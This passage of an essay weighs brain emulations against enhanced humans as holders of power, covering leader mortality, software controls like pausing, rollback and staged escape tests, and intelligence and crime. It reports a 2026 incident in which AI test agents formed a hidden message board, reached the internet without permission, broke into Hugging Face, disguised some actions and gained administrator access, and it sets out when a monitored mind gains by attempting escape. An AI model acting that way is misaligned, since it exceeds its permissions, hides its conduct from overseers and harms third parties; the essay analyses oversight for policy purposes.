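Finnveden and colleagues write mainly about de novo AI, which they expect to arrive before emulations. Their argument about storing and restarting minds also applies to emulations, because it requires only that the mind be software. Their argument about loyal staff applies less well, because copies of one person would each want their own happiness and might come into conflict, and human values drift more than would suit such an institution. They think engineers might have to modify emulations or supervise them closely to make up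 for this. They also warn that constantly resetting human minds would raise severe ethical problems, though an unscrupulous ruler might not care.

### What changes when a leader dies

In *Do Leaders Matter?*, Jones and Olken (2005) studied 57 national leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents between 1945 and 2000. For each leader, they compared average economic growth in the five years before the death with the five years after. The timing of these deaths had little to do with the economy. Rulers often lose office because the economy is failing, so comparing growth before and after all departures would mix up cause and effect.

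Growth jumps around in every country, so they tested whether it changed more at these deaths than it usually does. Let J be the variance of the changes at leaders' deaths divided by the variance that ordinary fluctuations would produce. If leaders made no difference, J would be about 1. They found 1.312. Growth in these countries typically varied by 6 percentage points, and each comparison period was 5 years, so:

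effect of a leader ≈ 6 × √((1.312 − 1) ÷ 5) ≈ 1.5 percentage points a year

This figure is the difference in growth between an average leader and one who is a standard deviation better, assuming that a successor's quality is unrelated to his predecessor's. Among autocrats, the difference was 2.1 percentage points. Jones and Olken detected no effect among democratic leaders, or among autocrats in countries with political parties.

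Across all 57 leaders' deaths, the average change in economic growth was almost exactly zero, although China's growth rose from 1.7% a year under Mao to 5.9% a year after his death. A leader's age and time in office did not predict whether growth would rise or fall afterwards. Death therefore removes good rulers as readily as bad ones, and it seems to make the most difference where no party or election limits the ruler.

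In *Hit or Miss?* (2009), the same two economists studied 298 assassination attempts on national leaders since 1875, of which 59 killed the target. Whether a bullet hits is largely luck, so the leaders who survived make a good comparison group. A move to democracy was 13 percentage points more likely after an autocrat's assassination than after a failed attempt. If an autocrat's supporters could restart him from a backup, killing him would amount to a failed attempt.

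These results are less informative about a world in which leaders never die, because every ruler in both studies was mortal and the people around him knew it. A minister who wants the top job can wait for a sick ruler of seventy-five to die, but has no reason to wait if the ruler will never leave. Coups might therefore become more common once natural deaths stopped, though we cannot estimate by how much from data on past deaths.

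### When a star scientist dies

The physicist Max Planck thought that new scientific truths win because their opponents eventually die. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested this idea on 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active, at a median age of 61. They used software that groups papers by subject to identify the 3,076 small subfields in which the scientists had been working, and compared each with similar subfields whose leading scientists had not died.

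After a star scientist's death, former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield than expected from the comparison, while scientists who had never worked with the star published 8.6% more. Their extra papers drew on different earlier research and were unusually likely to become highly cited. Within five years, these papers had fully offset the decline among collaborators.

Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders stayed away because they were reluctant to challenge a leading figure in her own field. The stars do not seem to have kept them out by controlling grants or journals. However, fewer outsiders entered a field when the star's collaborators held positions that let them limit access to funding or publication.

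An emulated star scientist could discourage newcomers for centuries, although her collaborators would also avoid the one-fifth fall in output that followed the deaths in the study by Azoulay and colleagues. But the study does not separate the effect of death from that of retirement, because all 452 scientists were active until they died. Compulsory retirement might have made as much room for outsiders. Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying their results to fields organised differently, such as pure mathematics, where teams are very small, or particle physics, where they are huge.

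### How long an ageless dictator would last

Cotton-Barratt (2022), in *Against immortality?*, fears that if people had stopped ageing centuries ago, some dictator would by now have conquered the world and kept it. A commenter replied by citing an interview in which the researcher Anders Sandberg described a statistical model of how age affects a leader's chance of losing power. In the model, authoritarian leaders who did not age would rule about four years longer than the average of roughly twelve. Few dictators die of natural causes, and most are removed by the people around them.

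Cotton-Barratt found this only somewhat reassuring, because an average can hide a few extreme cases. He imagined that 2% of dictators could hold a country for over 1,000 years. If 98 out of 100 dictators ruled for 16 years each and the other two for 1,000 each, those two would account for 2,000 of the 3,568 years of dictatorship. There have been too few past reigns to tell whether the true share is 2% or zero.

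Sandberg's model also removes only ageing. Backups would protect an emulated dictator from accidents and from assassins outside his circle, but much less from the colleagues who bring down most dictators, since those colleagues may have access to the servers.

### Dynasties, parties and firms

Power already passes from one person to another when a leader dies. A king leaves his throne to his daughter, and a ruling party or a company appoints a new head. But the successor may have different goals. If each new leader has an 80% chance of keeping the founder's main policy, and none revives it once it is gone, the policy has a 0.8^10, or about 11%, chance of surviving ten successions. An emulated founder who stayed in charge would avoid that risk because there would be no successions.

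How much successions matter is disputed. *AGI and Lock-in* cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. Both countries had powerful ruling parties, and Jones and Olken found no effect on growth in such countries. Both can be right, because Caplan is writing about ideology in two countries and Jones and Olken measured average growth across many. If Caplan is right, a leader who never died could have kept either country on its old course for much longer, even with a powerful party around him.

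### Longer lives for enhanced humans

The case for enhancement assumes that enhanced people will keep ordinary lifespans, but parents who can choose genes for intelligence may also be able to choose genes for long life. Very clever biologists might also work on ageing. *Forever Leaders*, a LessWrong post, warns that medicine and genetics could together produce rulers who never face a succession.

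Medicine has already weakened these limits slightly. Nyrup reports in *The Case Against Eternal Life* that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at about 55. He attributes the rise to medical advances and to dictators getting better at holding on to power. He links the rise to lower economic growth, more repression and more international conflict.

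A person who kept the yearly risk of death of a healthy young adult, very roughly 1 in 1,000, would live for about 1,000 years on average. For political purposes that is hardly a limit at all. The remaining difference from an emulation is that an ageless human can still die by violence. Jones and Olken counted 105 leaders who died in office, leaving out those killed during coups:

| Cause of death | Number of leaders | Could it remove a human who does not age? | Could it remove an emulation with a safe backup? |
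|---|---|---|---|
| Natural causes | 65 | Sometimes | No |
| Assassination | 28 | Yes | No |
| Accident | 12 | Yes | No |

An ageless human would also keep changing. After 300 years she might have abandoned the beliefs she held at forty, and nobody could restore her forty-year-old self to overrule her. Life extension could thus give a country a very old ruler, but not the unaltered founder that Finnveden and colleagues describe. They do list human immortality among the conditions that might make a society's values settle without anyone planning it, because new generations would no longer replace the old.

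Sandberg suggests term limits, perhaps a rule that nobody may hold the same job for more than a century. For emulations, the rule would have to cover copies, or a president could hand the office to a copy of herself. It would also have to specify whether the years are calendar or subjective, as would an emulation's prison sentence. Cotton-Barratt doubts that societies would adopt such limits, and a dictator could ignore them.

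### More to lose

Someone with a very long future might behave better, because she has more to lose by breaking the rules. How much more depends on her patience. Suppose an official values each year in her post at $100,000 and discounts the future by 5% a year. Twenty more years are worth about $1.25 million to her today, and an endless career is worth $2 million, so she would lose only 60% more if she were dismissed from the endless career. If she discounts by 1% a year, the same two careers are worth $1.8 million and $10 million, so she would lose more than five times as much.

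A dictator who expected to live for centuries would have more reason to resist removal, because he would lose more time in power. He might also manage the economy better. *No Country for Old Men*, a study of dictators in 116 countries, finds that growth falls as a dictator's time horizon shortens. Some of the harm that Nyrup associates with old dictators may therefore come from how little time they have left. Rulers who did not expect to die might avoid that harm, which would leave their subjects richer but no better able to replace them.

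### Old minds on fast computers

Hanson predicts that emulated minds will grow rigid within a few subjective centuries, which would restore some turnover. A chief executive running at 1,000 times human speed could be out of date within a year. She could slow down, but then faster rivals would outthink her. She could also return to a copy saved when she was fifty, which would restore her flexibility but erase everything she had learned since, including which colleagues had tried to remove her.

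The newspaper's stored founder can accept that loss of memory because her job is to judge each case as she would have at the start. Rigidity therefore limits emulations who govern daily much more than those an institution consults occasionally.

In Hanson's scenario, competition for jobs pushes ageing emulations into retirement, but an owner who lives on her investments does not need a job. Hanson notes that retirees can run slowly at very little cost and that indefinite lifespans may increase wealth inequality. If a retired emulation invested $1 million at 3% a year above inflation and spent almost nothing, she would have about $370 million after 200 years. Because she would not have died, the money would not have been divided among heirs or subject to inheritance tax. Hanson also expects older emulations to lie less and commit fewer crimes, so the police might never have a reason to investigate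 her.

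## Controls that only software allows

The strongest reply to the case for enhancement is that software allows new checks on emulations, some of them more powerful than anything a government can do to a human body. That case assumes that nothing will replace the ordinary checks once speed, copying and long life have weakened them. The police have to find a human embezzler, hold her and guard her until the trial, but whoever controls the computer that runs an emulated one can stop her with one command, and she cannot plan an escape while she is stopped.

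### Six controls over AI

Millidge listed six of these controls in the essay that kh answered. He was comparing enhanced humans with AI and did not apply the list to emulations, though he remarked that pausing or rewinding a brain would require advances that amount to uploading. The table adds emulations to his comparison.

| Control | Today's AI | Emulation | Enhanced human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing the design | In outline | The simulator, but not the brain | Very little |
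| Reading thoughts | Partly, often in plain English | Full recording, little understanding | Barely, and she would notice |
| Choosing the surroundings | Yes | Yes, after the scan | Partly |
| Pausing and rolling back | Yes | Yes | No |
| Editing | Yes, with side effects | By trial and error | Hardly at all |
| Copying a well-behaved mind exactly | Yes | Yes | No |

Engineers who train an AI choose its architecture, data and rewards, so they know how it learned, though they may not know what it learned. Engineers who build a brain emulation write only the program that calculates how signals pass between neurons. Everything that makes the emulation a particular person is in the connections they copy from the donor's brain.

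A brain emulation could work without anyone finding out how a brain learns or where it represents rewards. Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* reports that Randal Koene and Anders Sandberg, two longtime emulation researchers, concluded that emulation research might not speed up AI much, because emulation need not depend on understanding the brain's algorithms. That is good news for anyone worried about AI, but it also means that the first emulations could be as hard to predict as the people they came from. They could be even harder to predict because, as Kent points out, nobody knows whether neurons and synapses are enough to describe how a brain works.

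Feygin and colleagues report that many scientists think they could understand an emulation's power and limit it. Limiting it is more plausible than understanding it, because an operator can halve an emulation's computing power without knowing anything about what the emulation thinks.

### Reading a copied brain

A monitor could record every firing of an emulation's neurons without the emulation feeling anything, whereas a human always knows when she is wearing electrodes or lying in a scanner. If 86 billion simulated neurons each fire seven times a second, the monitor would record about 600 billion firings a second. The recording would be useful only to someone who could interpret it. Many of today's AI systems work through problems in ordinary words, called a chain of thought, which a second program can search for signs of cheating, but an emulation would produce no such text.

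Researchers might learn to read her thoughts by experiment. They could start 1,000 copies from one file, ask half of them to lie about a playing card and look for differences in the recordings. This would be much better controlled than any experiment on human volunteers, because the copies would be identical until they received the instruction. But a detector trained on lies about playing cards might miss a lie about a coup, and it might fail on emulations of other donors. Thought-reading could therefore arrive after many emulations were already at work.

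### False escapes and exact copies

An emulation sees and hears only what the program sends it. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine how a company might use this to test Emma, an emulation built around 2080. Her starting state averages the brain scans of thousands of volunteers, and engineers then train her until she thinks coherently, so she is not a faithful emulation of any one person. The engineers often deceive her into believing she has escaped into the real world, and offer her false chances to copy herself or exterminate her enemies. When she chooses badly, they erase her memory of the test, adjust her and try again.

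Nobody could choose the surroundings in which a faithful emulation grew up, because the donor's childhood was over before the scan. The donor may also have read about false escapes. Let r be the chance that an apparent opportunity is real, G what the emulation would gain from a real escape and L what she would lose by failing a test. She has a reason to try only if:

r × G > (1 − r) × L

If only one in 100 apparent chances to escape is real and the rest are tests, an emulation should expect to gain from trying only if escape is worth more than 99 times the penalty for failing a test. This is a strong deterrent, and an enhanced prisoner faces nothing like it, because she can usually tell whether a door is open. But the same uncertainty makes the tests less informative, since an emulation may behave well only because it suspects a trick. The deterrent also fails if the penalty is close to zero,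 as it would be for an emulation that expects to lose one day's memories and does not mind.

Exact copying is more dependable. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, suggests checking each copy against the original several times before running it, which should make copying errors extremely rare. But the check covers only the copy's starting state, and Bostrom warns that learning, growing up and acquiring new abilities can change a mind in unexpected ways.

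He proposes that an emulation could appoint an unaltered copy of herself as overseer before she alters her own mind. If the copy thinks the change has made her worse, it may reverse the change within an agreed period. An enhanced human who regrets taking an experimental drug can ask her friends for advice, but they cannot restore her brain to its earlier state.

### Pausing, rolling back and editing

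A pause removes the advantage of speed completely, because a paused emulation cannot use the months before a court order to prepare for it. A rollback can also restore an emulation to a file saved before she thought of the crime. If police rolled back Ada, the bookkeeper who sent the false invoices, they would also need to keep the later file, or they would destroy their best witness. Neither measure would affect her backup abroad.

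Millidge also lists merging branches of an AI that trained separately. This probably would not work for brain emulations, for the reason Hanson gave for doubting that copies could combine what each had learned.

The methods engineers use to edit AIs would only partly work on emulations. With an AI, engineers can calculate which small change to each connection would make an unwanted answer less likely, and apply all the changes together. They could attempt something similar on an emulation, but Millidge expects targeted changes to a human brain to damage other functions, because its parts are so interconnected. Engineers would mostly have to make a change, test the result and restore an earlier copy if it went wrong.

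This could take a lot of computing. In Emma's story, the stage at which engineers learn to control her goals lasts about 10 million subjective years but just under two calendar years, which is equivalent to running about five million emulations at human speed for that whole period. If each emulation needed one chip, the chips would cost $150 billion. If each needed the 190 chips that memory would now require, they would cost more than $28 trillion. Bradley and Saad offer the story as an illustration, not a forecast, and a company that started from one decent donor should need much less correction.

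### Noticing the attack on Hugging Face

These controls help only once somebody decides to use them. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The case is only partial evidence because these were language-model agents, not emulations. But there were many of them, they worked quickly and together, and their operator could stop them at any time. The dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published in August.

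| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff on call decide that the test can continue |
| 5 July | After another alert, OpenAI takes the affected system offline |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents in the new tests gain access to the internet |
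| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has had a security incident |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity on its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the break-in and stops the tests |

OpenAI made the link nine days after the break-in began, 23 days after the June alert and about eight weeks after the first sighting. On 17 July it had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the incident affected OpenAI's data. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

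The research organisations METR and Redwood Research studied the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's invitation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated on the message board, although OpenAI meant to keep them isolated from one another. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. More than 50 had joined within a few hours of the first message. The investigation concentrated on 7 to 13 July and did not examine how OpenAI detected the attack, so the detection dates come from the company's own account.

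The investigators had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had disguised some of their actions, always on a small scale. Good logs made it much easier to catch Ada, but only if she could not alter them.

Once OpenAI understood what was happening, it could act far faster than police could have detained 700 human burglars. Responders began shutting things down in the first hours of 20 July, and by 23 July they reported that they had stopped all work involving the family of research models that led the attack.

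OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since introduced would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes when a monitor finds something worrying. If they cannot rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes, they should pause the activity. An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would experience that hour as six weeks, but an hour is still much better than nine days.

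However, this monitoring depends on reading the agents' chains of thought, a control that would be largely unavailable for emulations. The emulations' operators would have to judge from actions alone, as OpenAI's staff mostly did in June and July.

Other differences make the comparison uncertain in both directions. OpenAI was measuring hacking ability with its usual safeguards switched off, and some of the tasks were impossible, which encouraged the agents to cheat. An emulation of a decent person might well refuse to attack another company to pass a test, while a dishonest one would know from long practice how to look innocent. Because of these differences, the incident is better evidence about the people watching, who had seen warning signs and let the test go on, than about how often emulations would misbehave.

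### Caps, registers and licences

A state could also limit emulations without interfering with their minds. A hardware cap would limit an emulation's computing power. A copy register would record every saved file and every running copy. A licensing rule would allow emulations to run only in approved data centres.

To limit the number of emulations by capping computing power, regulators must know how much each owner uses and how much an emulation needs. If the law allows each owner 1,900 chips and each copy needs 190, an owner can run ten copies. If better engineering reduces the requirement to one chip, the same cap permits 1,900 copies. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap, and owners would have a reason to hide their improvements. Unless the state capped all computing, inspectors would also need to tell an emulation from a weather forecast running on the same kind of chip.

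A register has to identify each emulation. A program can reduce a saved file to a short code that identifies it, but a running emulation changes with every new memory, so the code would stop matching almost at once. The register would instead need a signed record each time somebody copied, started, moved or stopped an emulation. Together, these records would show which emulation each copy came from. The register would also have to include backups, which are much easier to hide than running copies.

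Even an owner who wants to find every copy may miss one. On 29 July, six days after the reported shutdown, OpenAI found another version of a model from the same family still available, and shut that down too. OpenAI was searching its own computers in an emergency, whereas a public register would depend on reports from thousands of owners, some of them dishonest.

Licensing requires inspectors to know what runs inside each approved building, which they could check by working there. They must also know that no other building could run an emulation, which becomes harder to verify as each copy needs less hardware.

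### One stolen file

Someone who steals a painting leaves a gap on the wall, but a stolen file is still in its place the next morning, and every entry in the register still looks correct. Suppose a country licenses 1,000 data centres, and each has a 0.1% chance of losing a file to thieves in any year. The chance of at least one theft during the year is:

1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63%

An owner could pause an upload, roll her back or delete her, but any stolen copies would keep running. Bostrom expects that a population of uploads could double in days or less. At one doubling a day, a single stolen copy would become about a thousand in ten days.

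Someone who steals emulations still needs computers to run them, so a hardware cap withstands theft better than a register does. The cap's protection then depends on whether the thief can steal computing power too. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, conclude that emulation would be comparatively safe if owners can enforce their property rights in computing time. If computing time is easy to steal, they expect emulation to destabilise relations between states. They think it would be safer for emulation to come early, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. They also favour open research if the computers running emulations can be made secure, which they tentatively suggest is possible.

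The July incident counts against that hope. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on 19 July OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level access to part of the company's cloud infrastructure. An operator must control the computer to pause, roll back or edit an emulation. An emulation with administrator-level access could take control of her own off switch, and perhaps those of other emulations.

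There is no equivalent file for an enhanced human, since someone who stole her genome could at most produce a baby.

### Rules that cost money

Even if the files are safe and the inspectors competent, a country with a hardware cap still has to compete with countries without one. Bostrom considers this kind of problem, though he does not mention hardware caps. He feared that competition might favour uploads that give up leisure, or even consciousness, to become more productive, and he asked what could prevent it.

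Voluntary limits on copying would not be enough, because some people would make as many copies of themselves as they could. If one emulation in a million doubled her numbers every day, her copies would equal all the others in about 20 days. A state could forbid this or tax it until it was unprofitable. But a state that accepts lower output for the sake of something it values will fall behind states that do not, so competition would continue between states.

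If two countries start with economies of equal size, one might cap growth so that its economy doubles every two months while the other's doubles every month. After a year, the first economy would have grown 64-fold and the second 4,096-fold, leaving the first country with about 1.5% of their combined output. Its government could foresee this and might drop the cap in the first month. Bostrom expects such foresight, and he adds that with uploads the long-run effects may arrive quite soon.

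He concludes that only a singleton could maintain such limits, because it would have no rivals to punish it for imposing them. The singleton might be a world government, an alliance of leading powers, or even a widely shared moral code that includes its own means of enforcement.

The argument is strongest when growth is as fast as in this example. Countries have kept expensive labour and safety laws for generations without being conquered by neighbours with laxer ones, but none of those neighbours doubled its economy every month. Countries might also lose little from a cap at first, when few emulations exist and only a handful of firms can make the best chips. An agreement among the countries where those firms operate could then hold for a while. Bostrom himself says we do not know whether competition would lead to a terrible outcome, and that a singleton could make an oppressive regime global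 and permanent. If its rulers were emulations, people could not count on the rulers' deaths to end the regime.

Countries could compete over enhancement too, and one that banned it might eventually fall behind. But it would have about two decades to reconsider before its neighbour's first enhanced children grew up.

### If an emulation is a person

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) says that digital people will have no legally protected rights by default. It argues for giving them some, such as the right to own property, make contracts and sue humans who harm them, but warns that certain rights could make a takeover easier by giving digital people more legitimate power. Few governments have begun to consider the question. MINT's *AI Welfare*, a review of recent research, finds that the major frameworks for governing AI almost entirely omit digital minds.

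If an emulation is a person, pausing her is detention. The law could treat it much like arrest and let police pause a suspect for, for example, 72 hours before a judge has to approve. She would feel nothing, but if her spouse and friends run at 1,000 times human speed, they would live through more than eight years during the pause. A limit that seems strict to the police might therefore still be long enough to end her marriage.

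Rollback is harder to justify. Restoring the same suspect to last week's file would erase 19 subjective years, in which she might have raised a child or changed her mind about the crime. On the view Shulman took from Parfit, losing one day's memories is a small harm, but few people would say the same about losing 19 years. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving bodies and brains for later revival, notes that some supporters of emulation hold a stricter view, that each branch immediately becomes a distinct person and ending it is death. If they are right, every rollback kills someone to bring back an earlier version of her.

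All this assumes that an emulation can be harmed, but Kent notes that even a successful one might not be conscious. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) considers whether brains may have a kind of physical unpredictability that a program lacks, and whether that alone could make it acceptable to delete an emulation's file. A court would have to rule before scientists had settled these questions.

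When police roll an emulation back to an earlier saved copy, they may be killing the later version. A state could reduce this danger by ordering police to store the later file whenever they do this. Storage would take only a few hard disks, and the later version would be held in a detention that a court could end. But an overcautious state might accumulate many paused people whom nobody ever restarts.

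Deception and editing raise further objections. Feygin and colleagues find it hard to imagine an emulated human brain without emotions, so a staged disaster would cause real distress. In Bradley and Saad's story, the company induces fear when Emma has unwanted thoughts, and puts her through betrayal and bereavement to test whether her goals survive. It also rolls her back to an earlier state so often that she never sleeps, and she starts her working day believing she has just returned from a holiday. Bradley and Saad identify ten ways such treatment could wrong her. They do not claim that making an emulation safe ethically is impossible, but they want developers to wait until they know how.

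A hardware cap avoids most of these wrongs, because it limits the hardware an emulation may use but does not deceive her or alter her mind. But it is much less precise, since it slows honest emulations as much as dishonest ones.

Before being scanned, donors could consent to having their emulations paused or rolled back. Like Hanson's deletion contracts, this agreement would bind a copy who might no longer want it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests at least banning attempts to simulate living people without their consent.

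The more rights emulations have, the fewer software controls a state can use. A state that gave them the same protection as other citizens could pause a suspect for a few days and inspect data centres, but it could not search every mind or rewrite the ones it disliked. It could use every control only by denying emulations protections that it gives enhanced humans.

### Who holds the switch

Suppose one company runs ten million emulations, and they staff a country's hospitals, banks and tax office. They are extremely easy for the company to govern, because it can pause any of them, edit those who complain and replace the rest from file. The government is in a weaker position, because the company can threaten to pause them all, which would stop the country within minutes. When Emma's makers have finished with her, they prepare special editions for militaries and totalitarian regimes.

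Software controls therefore serve the public only if courts and voters can command whoever operates them. A judge can send the police to the home of a biologically enhanced embezzler, but stopping an emulation that embezzles may require the cooperation of the owner who ordered the crime.

*How do AI welfare and AI safety interact?* quotes a podcast exchange that raised a similar worry about AI. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, described one failure in which AI takes over and another in which humans hold all the power and ignore AI's interests. Shulman doubted that the two were symmetrical, and according to the post he thought an AI takeover might be even worse for AI welfare. With emulations, both failures can happen together, since a few people, perhaps including some emulations, could use obedient copies to rule everyone else.

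Dividing the controls would help. Five officials might each hold a digital key, with any three keys needed to edit an emulation, roll her back or delete her. A single operator could still pause her at once, because a pause is easy to undo and an emergency may leave only minutes. Anyone paused this way would have a right to a hearing.

The five officials should not all be copies of one person, because a single corrupt decision would then supply all the keys. They should also be people whom the company cannot pause or edit, such as biological judges. An enhanced judge might be better at spotting when the company's engineers were lying.

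## How enhanced humans could escape checks

An enhanced judge who is good at spotting lies may also be good at telling them. If she commits a crime, the police can stop her once they know she did it, because she has one body and thinks at an ordinary speed. But they first have to notice the crime and trace it to her, and intelligence helps an offender most at those two stages.

An enhanced person might also gain power legally, if people trust her judgement so much that they stop checking it. A government or a small group could keep the technology for itself and use enhanced people to escape the checks on its power.

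### Army tests and criminal records

The largest studies of intelligence and crime come from Nordic countries, where nearly every young man used to take an intelligence test for military service and the state keeps registers of criminal cases. *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by Family-Level Confounders?* (Frisell, Pawitan and Långström, 2012) matched the test scores of 700,514 Swedish men with their convictions for violence up to 2009. The test scored each man from 1 to 9, with 5 as the average, and violent convictions were rarer at each higher score.

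Some of this difference comes from upbringing, which enhancement would not change. Frisell and colleagues compared brothers because they share much of their upbringing. Among full brothers, the link between ability and violence was about half as strong as among men in general. If the whole link were causal, their coefficients imply that moving from the middle category of ability to the top would cut a man's chance of a violent conviction from about 6% to 1%. If only the link found between brothers were causal, his chance would fall to about 2.4%. Higher intelligence may therefore make people less violent, but by less than the raw figures suggest.

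*Initiation into crime* (Galloway and Pudney, 2011) studied Norwegian men born from 1977 to 1981. At the age of greatest risk, men in the lowest intelligence category were 6 to 17 times as likely as those in the highest to receive their first criminal charge, depending on the type of crime. The paper suggests that clever young men have more to lose, because a criminal record would damage their better prospects in lawful work.

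A register of charges includes only the offenders whom the police catch:

chance of appearing in the register = chance of committing a crime × chance that the police charge the offender

If the least able men are charged ten times as often as the ablest, police would have to be ten times as likely to charge a less able offender for the two groups to be equally criminal. Galloway and Pudney doubt that detection explains the whole pattern. They cite a New Zealand study that compared young offenders known to the police with others who admitted to just as much crime but had not been caught. The two groups had similar IQs, and both scored lower than young people who had not offended.

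A third study, *Intelligence and criminal behavior in a total birth cohort*, by Joseph Schwartz and colleagues (2015), covers nearly all the men born in Finland in 1987. It found that offending mostly fell in a straight line as intelligence rose, with some curvature at the very top and bottom. According to the summary in *Smarter People Commit Less Crime*, the decline levelled off or slightly reversed at the highest scores. The Finnish study followed the men only from age 15 to 21, when few people have access to a company's accounts.

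The Swedish study counted only violent crime, and the Norwegian one left out economic offences. Neither would count a finance director who stole money through a fake supplier, although intelligence helps most with that kind of crime.

### What a clever thief has to lose

The Norwegian study includes a model in which ability has two opposite effects on crime. Ability raises the value of an honest career but also lowers the chance of detection, which could in principle cancel or outweigh the first effect.

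The bookkeeper in the earlier example stayed honest because her expected penalty of $1.2 million (a 30% chance of losing $4 million) exceeded the $1 million she could steal. Suppose an enhanced bookkeeper has a career worth twice as much, which raises the penalty to $8 million. If her skill halves the chance of detection to 15%, the expected penalty is still $1.2 million. If it cuts the chance to 10%, the expected penalty falls to $800,000, which is less than she could steal.

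Which effect is stronger depends on the crime. Being clever helps little in robbing a shop, because witnesses and cameras work the same way against everyone. It helps much more in committing a fraud that nobody else in the company understands.

### Crimes that very clever people admit to

In *Criminal Genius* (2016), James Oleson, a criminologist at the University of Auckland, describes his survey of 465 adults with an average IQ of 148.7 and 756 controls with an average of 115.4. The survey covered 72 offences, from abusing privileges at work to homicide. The high-IQ group reported more offending than the controls.

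*Self-Reported Violent Offending Among Subjects with Genius-Level IQ Scores* (Oleson and Chappell, 2012) covers eight of these offences, including robbery, kidnapping and carrying a concealed weapon. The high-IQ group reported more offences and more arrests, but fewer convictions. Very clever offenders may be good at talking their way out of trouble, though they may also be able to afford better lawyers.

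The survey is weak evidence about clever people in general. Quartz reports that most of the high-IQ group belonged to a society for people with exceptional scores, whose members may differ from other clever people. Oleson also recruited some prisoners for the high-IQ group but none for the control group, which consisted of university students. He surveyed the two groups seven years apart and had to estimate some IQs from education or occupation. The share of people who admitted to any white-collar offence rose with IQ, but those offences included copying copyrighted material.

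Oleson's interviews also show how a clever person can come to break the law. *High-IQ Crime*, a set of slides for a talk by Oleson, quotes a former management consultant who had no criminal record until he lost his job. At 43 he carried out what he called a feasibility study of bank robbery, then robbed three banks. The police caught him at the third, which he had already decided would be his last, and detectives told him that they would probably never have caught him if they hadn't done so then. A member of the high-IQ society said that very intelligent people sometimes lose respect for laws because they see the hypocrisy of those who make them.

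Oleson considers the possibility that intelligence protects against crime only up to a point. He quotes a psychologist who wrote in 1942 that the best IQ to wish for a child was between 130 and 150. The slight upturn in the Finnish data fits this idea, but it could also be due to chance, because the group at that end of the scale is small.

### Seven standard deviations

Even the very clever people in these studies are far below the level that Benson-Tilsen wants to reach.

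| Group | IQ | Standard deviations above average | Roughly one person in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top category in the Swedish and Norwegian tests | About 126 and above | 1.75 and above | 25 |
| Average of Oleson's high-IQ group | 149 | 3.2 | 1,700 |
| Benson-Tilsen's target | 205 | 7 | 1 trillion |

Such people are one in a trillion, so there is less than a 1% chance that even one is alive today, and nobody can measure how often they commit crimes. Predictions made by extending existing results to them can't be trusted. Extending the Swedish trend to seven standard deviations would predict one violent offender in about 90,000 men, while extending Oleson's results would predict more crime than among ordinary people.

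Even if enhanced people committed fewer crimes, they might still do more harm, because each crime could be more damaging. If they offended a tenth as often as others but each offence did a hundred times as much damage, they would do ten times as much damage per person.

### If a tenth of them are dangerous

Millidge objects to enhancement mainly because people want power, status and pleasure, and often become worse when they have more power. Clever sociopaths already plan betrayals and coups. He argues that a society that made much cleverer people would soon depend on their decisions, with no way to read their thoughts or return them to an earlier state.

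He was comparing enhanced humans with AI. His point about motives gives no reason to prefer emulations, because a faithful emulation of a power-hungry person is power-hungry too. His point about reading and rolling back minds favours emulations only where operators can understand a recorded brain and the law lets them restore an earlier copy.

Millidge then asks what a society would do if 10% of an enhanced generation turned out to be brilliant sociopaths plotting to take over. It could execute them, imprison them for life or try to brainwash them, and he thinks any of these would quickly lead to dystopia.

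The police would also have to work out which 10% were dangerous. With his ten million births a year, each year's cohort would include one million dangerous children and nine million harmless ones. A psychological test that was right for 90% of each group would flag 900,000 of the dangerous children and miss 100,000. It would also flag 900,000 of the harmless ones, so it would be wrong about half the children it flagged. The dangerous ones would also have a strong reason to cheat on the test and the intelligence to do it.

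Criminal law normally avoids this problem by waiting until someone commits a crime. Waiting works for embezzlement, since a court can return the money, but not for a crime that nobody can undo, such as releasing a biological weapon.

Replies to *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future* mostly accept that some enhanced people would be dangerous. One commenter would be comfortable if 1% of them were psychopaths, because the other 99% could deal with them. The commenter thinks 10% is rather high, unless many participants in the genetic studies had cheated on their intelligence tests, in which case clinics might select for a tendency to cheat.

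This is a good reply as long as honest enhanced people hold the jobs that check on the dangerous ones. An ordinary auditor may be unable to follow an enhanced embezzler's accounts, but an enhanced auditor could, and even at Millidge's 10% there would be nine honest enhanced people for every dangerous one. The commenter contrasts this with AI, where one careless project can harm everyone because AI is easy to copy. Emulations pose the same risk, since a careless owner could run a million copies of one dangerous mind, while a careless clinic would produce dangerous children one at a time.

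kh's point that enhanced people would grow up in different families and countries helps here too. A dangerous twenty-year-old in Brazil and another in Japan would not know about each other, so they would run the usual risks of recruiting accomplices.

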